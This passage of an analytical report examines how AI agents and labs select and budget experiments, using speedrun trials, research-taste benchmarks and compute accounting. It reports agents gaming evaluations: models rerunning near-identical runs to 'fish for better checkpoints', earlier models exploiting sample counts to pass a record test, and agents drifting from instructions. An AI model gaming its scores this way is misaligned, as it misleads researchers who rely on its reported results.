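In one example, the best learning rate in the smaller experiments was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. For a model with 536 million parameters and more training text, the untrained agent chose 0.0055, the highest rate available. The trained agent chose 0.00195, which improved the result by 0.67%. Its reasoning was still imprecise, because the trend with model size alone suggests a rate below 0.00069, and the agent did not calculate how much the extra text should raise the rate.

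Guo and colleagues estimate that the method would use 3.6 times less compute than separate searches if a developer had 30 large experiments to configure. They tested it on far fewer tasks and extrapolated from the average compute used. Most of the method's compute goes into the small experiments at the start, so the saving would be smaller with fewer tasks.

### Greedy search

An LLM tends to search greedily, meaning that it keeps making changes near the best configuration so far. Redko and colleagues isolated this habit by asking three LLMs to minimize unknown mathematical functions. The prompt contained only the allowed ranges and the results so far, so knowledge about training was no help. Each method had 50 trials per problem. Coverage is the share of the search space that the trials explored:

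| Problems | Average wins, LLM against CMA-ES | LLM's coverage | CMA-ES's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with many local minima, two variables | 82–18 | 35% | 45% |
| Equations from physical systems, two variables | 40–60 | 22% | 71% |
| Standard test functions, two variables | 26–22 | 26% | 37% |
| Standard test functions, five variables | 13–35 | 20% | 41% |

The LLMs did well where many local minima were good enough, and badly where the best point was isolated or the space had more dimensions. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points and asked it to continue the search. The next proposal was always close to the best point so far, even when the model was prompted to act as a Bayesian optimizer. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest of the three models, lost to CMA-ES by 40 to 60 on the physical problems and by 16 to 32 in five dimensions.

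Li's experiments suggest that greedy search is often good enough for ordinary tuning. Li also tried simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse configuration to escape a local minimum, and running several agents in parallel. Neither improved the results, and both used two to three times as many evaluations. Li's explanation is that the LLM proposes only conventional configurations, and that narrow region may contain just one good area.

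The two sets of results are compatible because greedy search works when the best configuration is close to common practice and fails when it is unusual. The best configuration for a well-known fine-tuning method is probably close to common practice. On the vehicle data set it was unusual, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the default even with 40 evaluations. In a test of generated GPU code, Redko and colleagues found that a classical search program beat an LLM agent on about 70% of the tasks with unusual input sizes.

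Telling an LLM to explore more doesn't reliably help. Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, found that using a single prompt for both planning and proposing made Llama 3.3 70B unstable and prone to converge too early. The search was steadier when one agent set how much to explore and another chose the configuration, and on a hyperparameter task this setup was competitive with Bayesian optimization. On a function with a long, narrow valley, the planning agent treated slow progress as a dead end and began exploring elsewhere, while ordinary expected improvement kept moving towards the minimum.

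## How AI agents choose and pay for experiments in open-ended research

Hyperparameter searches begin with a list of settings and a range for each. In open-ended research, an agent also has to decide what to test, how many times to repeat an experiment and when to give up on an idea. Several groups tested AI agents on these decisions in 2026, mostly with only a few runs per model.

### The expenditure horizon

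METR compares agents and people at equal total spending using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent gets more for the money only below this budget. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* describes an early crossover of this kind, in which agents outperformed human experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts did better when both had eight.

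The test problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest introduced earlier. To estimate how much human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that gives the earlier figure of roughly $2,500.

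In July 2026, METR reported on six agent runs that started from a record set in March. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips at once and spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The two best models were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

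Let A(x) be the agent's percentage gain after spending x dollars. The horizon h is the budget where

A(h) = h / 2,500

METR considers its own harness (the software that connects the model to its tools and chips) inefficient. It expects a better one to lower costs but not to change the horizon much, and probably not to raise the maximum speedup. The horizon would barely move because, under the formula, it is limited by the maximum speedup. If Opus 4.8 can't get beyond a 1.5% gain, its horizon can't exceed 1.5 × $2,500 = $3,750, even if all its experiments were free. That maximum is less certain, because the newer models' gains were still growing roughly with the logarithm of spending.

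People used far less compute than AI agents for similar gains. The two human contributors set 25 records between them and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, or about $240 to $320 per record, although one also used a free chip. In a $10,000 agent run, $7,000 to $9,000 goes to experiments, and the gain is worth one or two human records. One contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

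The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work, which METR calls highly uncertain. If human work costs $1,000 per 1% improvement, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The horizon also includes some gains that the contest's maintainer would reject as too brittle. The maintainer would accept about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5, and described most of the changes as fiddling with knobs.

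### Keeping lucky results

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. An agent that tries many changes and keeps the one that measures fastest is selecting partly for lucky measurements, as in the earlier example of 64 equally good configurations. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. Even if all of them were equally fast, the best measurement would be about 3.1 standard deviations better than the true value.

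The agent then builds on the false improvement, so later experiments start from a program that is no better than the original. Measuring the real gain requires new runs, because the agent chose the variant for its results in the earlier ones. METR did at least 40 more runs of every solution with claimed progress.

That was affordable because one training run takes about 86 seconds on eight chips. At the earlier price of $1.60 per GPU-hour, the training time for 40 runs costs about $12, while 40 full runs of the billion-parameter model would cost $14,800. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about a similar contest for image classifiers, measures each solution with 200 runs.

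### The trial of 153 runs

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs by 18 models on another track of the speedrun. The score is the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a loss of 3.28. The agents started from a baseline that took 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed human record was 2,600. Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access.

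| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Chip-hours available by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 1,670 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 560 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 580 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 1,170 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 210 |

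Opus 4.8 reduced the number of steps by 8% in Prime Intellect's test, whereas it reduced training time by 1.5% in METR's. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. METR's agents started from the contest's 78th record, which already included nearly two years of improvements by people and some by AI agents, while Prime Intellect's started from a baseline that lacked many known improvements. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

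Prime Intellect found that most models came up with similar ideas and differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when models were compared at the same number of experiments. Weaker models abandoned families of ideas after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea being tested. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful change this way. Stronger models reran experiments with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning a setting it had already tested under an older version of the program.

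The stronger models also repeated experiments selectively. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas. Running each one eight times takes 800 runs. Running all of them once, the best 20 three more times and the best five another eight times takes 100 + 60 + 40 = 200 runs, a fourfold reduction if no good idea drops out early.

In 42 runs, agents found that they could reduce the noise by comparing two programs on the same random seed. The seed determines the initial parameters, and changing it shifts the loss much more than repeating a run with the same seed does, so sharing a seed cancels much of the random variation. If repeats on one seed have a third of the standard deviation of runs on different seeds, and the seed affects both programs equally, the comparison needs a ninth as many runs.

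To count as a record, a program's average loss over eight runs had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. A program whose true loss is exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in 1,000 attempts. But if an agent submits 100 such programs, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

so even a strict test becomes weaker when the agent can keep trying. In earlier trials, some models had exploited the number of samples to pass the test, which is why Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs and the seeds.

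The ranking of models is noisy too. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, more than the 35-step gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect usually launched at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the table shows each model's best case.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an earlier trial, in May, in which two agents used 14,000 H200-hours on about 10,000 runs. They reduced the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

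### Rediscovering a human method

InnovationEval, from the research group Epoch AI, tests whether an agent can find one large improvement, whereas a speedrun rewards many small ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a technique for reinforcement learning on language models. The results were compared with SDPO, a method published after both models' training data ended. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which introduced SDPO, standard methods learn from a single score per attempt, while SDPO also learns from written feedback such as error messages.

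GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and at equal running time the part that counted under the rules achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", so at least some of this was deliberate.

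GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released later, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method's performance. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results. Owen and Bye conclude that finding an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks. So far, InnovationEval covers only this discovery.

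### Unspent budgets and weak tests

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, evaluated an agent without a fixed score. In their "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors review the result. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two such questions, each with six days, $3,000 for tokens and a separate budget of chip time. One question was how to control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

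The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small synthetic or hand-picked data sets and dropped them quickly. On the tabular question, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110 hours before the original deadline. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

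An agent that selects on noise keeps bad ideas, and one that relies on weak tests also discards good ones. If a test has only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea without a visible effect will discard 70% of the ideas that work and waste the compute it spent on them.

Kirgis and colleagues list five recurring failures: poor judgment of what makes publishable research, uncreative responses to problems, failure to abandon dead ends, drifting away from instructions, and poor awareness of resources. Both agents used less than half of their token budget, even though they could check it at any time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the tabular task with different software, made the opposite mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left by the time it began to test one at larger scale.

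The researchers doubt that more time or compute would have changed the outcome, since the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and data, not the amount. The evidence comes from two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team also discloses that it already thought runaway self-improvement was unlikely soon. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) observed premature stopping and shallow search on a wider set of 100 tasks, but couldn't rule out that resource pressure contributed to both.

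### More chips, same quality

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of compute directly. Three agents used its ResearchArena system to write 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics, and none was good enough for a leading conference. About half were underpowered, for example because they used one small data set or a single random seed. The share ranged from 26% for Claude Code to 82% for Kimi Code.

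Zhang and colleagues then had the Codex agent repeat the eight topics that need GPUs, using H100 chips instead of a slower A6000. Average review scores fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the limit was the agent's ability to design experiments, not its compute.

This conclusion may not apply to every agent. Codex planned only 5.7 experiments per paper, fewer than the other two agents, and often presented its work as a pilot study. Faster chips can't help much when an agent plans so few experiments, but they might still help one with a longer list of useful experiments. Another limitation is that the scores came from AI reviewers.

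### Measuring the choice of experiments by itself

A research project can fail because of bad code as well as bad choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by having the model under test only propose experiments and interpret results, while a fixed Claude Opus 4.8 agent writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100. Human experts used the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best expert attempt on each task is the baseline.

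The main measure is the model's savings factor over that expert. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it would match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Since December 2025, the factor for frontier models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 14.6 months. Much of the recent progress has been in reaching good results with less compute.

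Jaffe and Sherburn compare each of the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and then convert the result into human units, rather than calculating the factor from the human runs alone. This conversion assumes that savings factors multiply across models. The factor also applies to experiments that run one after another, and a larger cluster wouldn't give the same benefit as faster learning from each result.

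TasteVal's tasks have clear scores and fast feedback, while agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what counted as an answer. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in those evaluations. But a clear score isn't enough by itself, since InnovationEval also had one and its agents still failed to find a comparable method.

### Judging an idea before running it

Rejecting an idea without running any experiment is the filter that uses the least compute. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Fable 5 did best, agreeing with those preferences on 60% of pairs, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to 50%. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even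 Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about what would work. Other studies use the results of real experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time, such as o3, were no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would perform better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) therefore trains small models for this task, to shortlist ideas before anyone implements them. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) points out, however, that a researcher can know which idea is better without knowing how large the difference will be. The researcher needs both to decide whether the better idea is worth a run.

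To see what 60% accuracy would save, suppose that a fraction p of ideas work. A researcher generates two, asks a model which is better and tests only that one. If both work, the choice doesn't matter. If exactly one works, the model picks it with probability a. The chance that the tested idea works is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

With p = 0.1, this gives:

| Accuracy of the choice | Chance that the tested idea works | Experiments per success | Savings factor |
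|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 10% | 10 | 1 |
| 60% | 11.8% | 8.5 | 1.2 |
| 77% | 14.9% | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 19% | 5.3 | 1.9 |

An accuracy of 60% would save about 15% of the experiments. The uncertainty in TASTE allows a true accuracy from 50% to 70%, which would save between 0% and 26%. These estimates assume that the model is as good at predicting results as at agreeing with experts.

The benefit grows with the number of ideas to choose from. Suppose exactly one of eight ideas works and the model compares them in a knockout tournament. With 60% accuracy, the working idea wins all three rounds with probability 0.6³, or 22%, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. With 77% accuracy, it wins 46% of the time. These figures assume that the model's errors are independent, but a model that undervalues an idea in one round may well do so in the next.

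Predictions seem to save more when an agent writes many versions of a program for a well-defined task. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that predicts which solutions are better before running any. It converged six times as fast as agents that ran everything, and its results were 6% better. Choosing between two candidates can at most double the success rate, so the sixfold speedup presumably comes from screening several at a time. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict a program's error messages, training logs and validation score from its code. Agents that used these predictions had up to 22.1% higher average performance and spent less time on real runs.

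Whether such a filter saves money depends on the price of a run. If each judgment costs $0.05, like the learning-curve forecasts described earlier, the judgments for a filter with 60% accuracy cost about $0.42 per success. For the billion-parameter model, the filter saves about $565 of full runs per success. For a five-minute run that costs $0.13, it would save only about $0.20, which is less than the judgments cost.

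## What AI developers report from their own research programmes

Companies that train large models run far more experiments than any outside trial of agents, and some publish figures about them. These figures have no control group, so they don't show how the research would have gone if the company had chosen its experiments differently.

### How compute divides between experiments and final runs

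OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and the final training runs of the models it released took roughly a tenth of that. The estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026:

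| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run from its operation count, as with the billion-parameter run at the start. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $2.5 million on chips that sustain 25% of their rated speed and rent for $2.25 an hour. But they consider sustained speeds of 15% to 35% and rents of $1.50 to $3.00 plausible for pretraining, so the same run could cost anywhere from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% if the Hailuo model family, whose compute is especially uncertain, is excluded. OpenAI's total is uncertain too because,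 as Epoch AI notes, it is based on projections reported in the press.

Only part of the other 90% goes to experiments. It includes what Epoch AI calls derisking runs, the trials that prepare a final run, but also generating synthetic data, basic research and training models that are never released. The shares measure spending, not operations, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar because chips sit idle while jobs fail, wait or need debugging.

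Suppose a developer spends 10 units of compute on final runs, 50 on experiments and 40 on everything else. A method that halves the compute per experiment would free 25 units, enough to make the final runs 3.5 times as large. The developer could instead run twice as many experiments, which would leave the shares unchanged. A large share for experiments is therefore a reason to want better selection, but it can't show whether a developer already selects well.

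Denain and Wu used these numbers to check whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively more on final runs, as they should if they can copy what works elsewhere and skip much of the searching. MiniMax's spending fits this pattern but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. OpenAI's 2024 split may also be out of date, since the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at roughly three times its 2025 budget.

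### Small runs that guided large ones

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes fitting a scaling law with a floor, the same form DataDecide used, to models each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. Ten such pilot runs would add at most 0.1% to the compute of the final run. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Other abilities changed less regularly with scale. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

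An accurate forecast lets a developer commit to a large run with less risk, but how much compute it saves, if any, depends on what the developer would have done without it, and nobody trained several models of GPT-4's size for comparison. The Llama 3 developers used pilot runs to choose the size of their largest model. Each pilot took between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and the final run took 3.8 × 10²⁵, so even a hundred pilots of the largest size would have used only 2.6% as much compute as the final run.

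Few reports give enough detail to set pilot compute against the run it served. Among the projects described in earlier sections, the ratio varies enormously:

| Project | Pilot work | Compute, as a share of the large run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters (2024) | One annealing test of a data source | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 version, 6.7 billion parameters (2022) | μTransfer search on a small proxy | 7% |
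| Mixture of experts, 12 billion parameters (2026) | 28 runs to fit a learning-rate formula | About 100% |
| ScaleRL (2026) | Tests of reinforcement-learning design choices | About 300% |

The ScaleRL figure is correct only if the project's 400,000 GPU-hours include the 100,000-hour run whose result it predicted. ScaleRL and DataDecide were also both studies meant for other people to use. DataDecide took 820,000 chip-hours, about 60% of what the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took. If the compute for such studies were divided among many later models, the share for each model would be much smaller.

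Each of the low percentages covers one decision, and a developer makes many. Some reports openly omit the compute used for the others. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gives a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours for the official training, which excludes earlier research and ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time). Adding up published pilots would therefore greatly underestimate the compute developers use for experiments.

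Published forecasts are probably also better than typical ones. Suppose half of all forecasts from small runs come close, and developers publish 90% of the hits and 10% of the misses. Readers would then see forecasts that succeed 90% of the time. Sweeps that find nothing make uninteresting papers, and developers may want to keep useful ones secret. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reports that Anthropic has a team, Science of Scaling, that works on reducing uncertainty before the company commits compute. The share of the team's forecasts that miss would be more informative than any single success.

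### Agents that watch training runs

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization. Monitoring runs was among the uses of agents that had grown notably since January. High-level planning, which would include deciding which experiments are worth running, remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

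Results by type of task followed in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

A 79% success rate on checks isn't the share of faults that an agent catches, and it doesn't include a rate of false alarms. Treating it as a catch rate still gives a rough idea of the possible saving. In the case that Bergsma and colleagues described, a fault began 60% of the way through a run and people noticed it at 90%, which wasted 30% of a run. If 10 of every 100 runs had a fault like that, an agent that caught 79% of them at once would save

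10 × 0.79 × 0.3 ≈ 2.4 full runs

or about 2% of the compute. Wrongly abandoning five healthy runs at their midpoint would cancel the saving. An agent that only pauses a run and calls a researcher would do much less damage, since training can resume from a checkpoint.

Keeping chips busy may matter more than stopping bad runs. Suppose crashed jobs and waiting leave a research cluster idle 30% of the time, and agents that restart jobs overnight reduce this to 20%. The same chips then complete 80/70, or about 1.14 times, as many experiments. OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and traffic has fallen in an internal channel where researchers used to ask other teams for technical help. Reducing idle time allows more experiments per dollar without changing which experiments researchers choose.

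The agents also cost money. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. The $370 estimate for the billion-parameter model assumes a price of $1.60 per GPU-hour. At that price, $600 would rent 375 GPU-hours, enough for about 1.6 runs of the model.

### Three records of overall progress

If developers were learning much more from each experiment, their models should improve faster. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each released evidence on this since October 2026.

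METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed of these reports. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result, which is that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

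METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether experiments were short of compute.

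Another possible explanation for Anthropic's doubling of pace is that it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived and AI agents were too weak to have caused it.

OpenAI's record covers only pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on held-out code from the company. Log-perplexity is the same as validation loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight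 lines to the series. The loss fell at a rate of 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, fell at a rate of 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

Raschka would like to see the same plot against training compute. Without it, a reader can't tell a better method from a larger training run. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the break could have ordinary causes. In that explanation, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare compute for scaling. The steep line also covers less than a year.

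Pretraining loss does not measure changes made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, makes the same point about loss. A developer could greatly improve its selection of reinforcement-learning experiments without affecting these curves.

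By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. It attributed an unusually good result from one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. The company's experiments may still have improved, since better experiments could have offset the effect of harder problems. By late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

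### Why the causes can't be separated

The formula introduced at the start for the pace of research helps to explain the difficulty. Let q be how much researchers learn from each unit of compute, relative to before. Better selection has the same effect as more compute, so the formula becomes

pace ∝ labor^0.55 × (q × compute)^0.45

Compute and q appear only as a product. Even someone who trusted the exponents completely couldn't tell them apart from the pace alone, and labor adds a third unknown. All of these combinations give METR's 1.9:

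| Labor | Compute for experiments | Learning per unit of compute (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 times | Unchanged |
| 1.9 times | Unchanged | 1.9 times |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 4.2 times |

The second row is close to the argument in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is then below 50%. The formula gives a similar figure. If labor and compute grew together and jointly produced METR's 80%, labor's part is 55% of that, or 44% of the total. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a different quantity, and Denain and Wu's estimates suggest it can be much larger.

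Better algorithms complicate the accounting further. An optimizer that cuts training compute by a factor of 1.4 is a result of past experiments, and it also reduces the compute needed for later ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated improvements in data from improvements in models by training models with each year's public recipe on each year's public data. At 10¹⁹ operations, they attribute a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2019 and 2025 to data and a 3.7-fold gain to models. Their method works because anyone can rerun an old recipe, but it can't show how many experiments the recipe's inventors needed or how many a better search would have saved.

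The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI says its compute had also grown significantly since 2025, and more experiments do not necessarily mean more learning from each. That same month, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models. In the reinforcement-learning workloads OpenAI analyzed, the compute allocated to those models fell by 59% the following week, and work on other models used about 85% of the freed compute. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers had experiments waiting for chips.

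## Whether the savings are bounded or compound

A researcher who already knew which of the 64 configurations was best would train only that one, which takes one full run. Successive halving takes the equivalent of 3.25 full runs, so no other way of searching the same list can save more than a further factor of 3.25. Testing on small proxies reduces the total to 1.64 full runs, after which the most that can still be saved is a factor of 1.64. The 20-fold and 39-fold savings in those examples came mostly from abandoning a very wasteful baseline, which a researcher can do only once.

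Longer lists hardly change this. With n candidates, successive halving that keeps a quarter at each cut takes

1 + 0.75 × log₄ n

full runs, which is 4.75 for 1,024 candidates. The savings factor over exhaustive testing rises from 20 to 216, but perfect foresight would beat successive halving by a factor of only 4.75.

### A saving on part of the compute

Developers use only part of their research compute for search. Suppose search takes 60%, and the other 40% goes to final runs, synthetic data and other work that better selection doesn't affect. A method that divides the search compute by s leaves 0.4 + 0.6/s of the original total. If s is 20, this is 0.43, so total compute falls by a factor of 2.3. If search took no compute, the factor would be 1/0.4, or 2.5.

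| Share of compute used for search | Overall factor if search takes half the compute | Overall factor if search takes a twentieth | Overall factor if search is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 6.9 | 10 |

The true share isn't public. Denain and Wu estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute is used outside the final runs, but this figure includes much besides experiments.

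A developer could also keep the same search budget and test 20 times as many configurations. But by the earlier formula for random search with eight hyperparameters, this would only about halve the gap to the lowest possible loss.

One of the five AI researchers Forethought interviewed gave a different reason to expect the savings to be bounded. This researcher called choosing experiments a crucial skill but said that many people already excel at it and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. The researcher also thought that analyzing past experiments gives little guidance about what to try next. The point about noise is supported by the earlier calculation, in which it took 62 runs to have an even chance of detecting a small difference. Knowing in advance which comparison to make wouldn't reduce that number.

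These limits apply when the list of candidates and the compute per run are fixed. A researcher who knew in advance how each of 64 learning rates would perform would still miss a better network design that wasn't on the list.

### Why savings factors don't simply multiply

Suppose a model can predict, without training any of the 64 configurations, which 16 are worth testing. Fully training only those 16 instead of all 64 cuts compute by a factor of 4. Successive halving alone cuts it by a factor of 20. The combined factor can't be the product of the two, nearly 80, because even a researcher who knew the best configuration in advance would need one full run to train it, which limits the factor to 64.

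The prediction and the first cut of successive halving remove the same 48 weak candidates. With successive halving, each of those candidates would have trained for only 1/64 of a run anyway, so predicting them in advance saves 0.75 full runs instead of 48. Combining small proxies with early stopping has the same problem:

| Method | Compute, in full runs | Savings factor | Factor expected from multiplying |
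|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 16 | 4 | – |
| Successive halving alone | 3.25 | 20 | – |
| Prediction and successive halving | 2.5 | 26 | 79 |
| Small proxies alone | 1.64 | 39 | – |
| Small proxies with successive halving | 1.03 | 62 | 768 |
| Perfect foresight | 1 | 64 | – |

Gundlach and colleagues measured overlap of this kind among improvements to training itself. They tested changes to the network design, optimizer and other parts of training one at a time. Multiplying the separate savings gave a predicted 21.7-fold saving over their LSTM baseline, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold saving.

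Adding a method can even make a search worse. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) describes building an automatic network designer one component at a time. BOHB did at least as well as plain Bayesian optimization on every test data set. Starting the BOHB search with the best configuration from each of 100 earlier data sets sometimes did worse than BOHB alone, because trying them all took too long. Starting with a shorter, carefully chosen list reliably helped.

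Speedups measured at different search budgets don't multiply. *HPOBench* (2021) found large speedups from short or small test runs when the search budget was small, but much less benefit when it was large.

Savings multiply when they remove different kinds of waste. An optimizer that cuts the compute of every run by a factor of 1.4 reduces the search's compute from 3.25 old full runs to 2.3. It also lowers the perfect-foresight limit from 1 old full run to 0.71, because the final run takes less compute too.

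### How savings could compound

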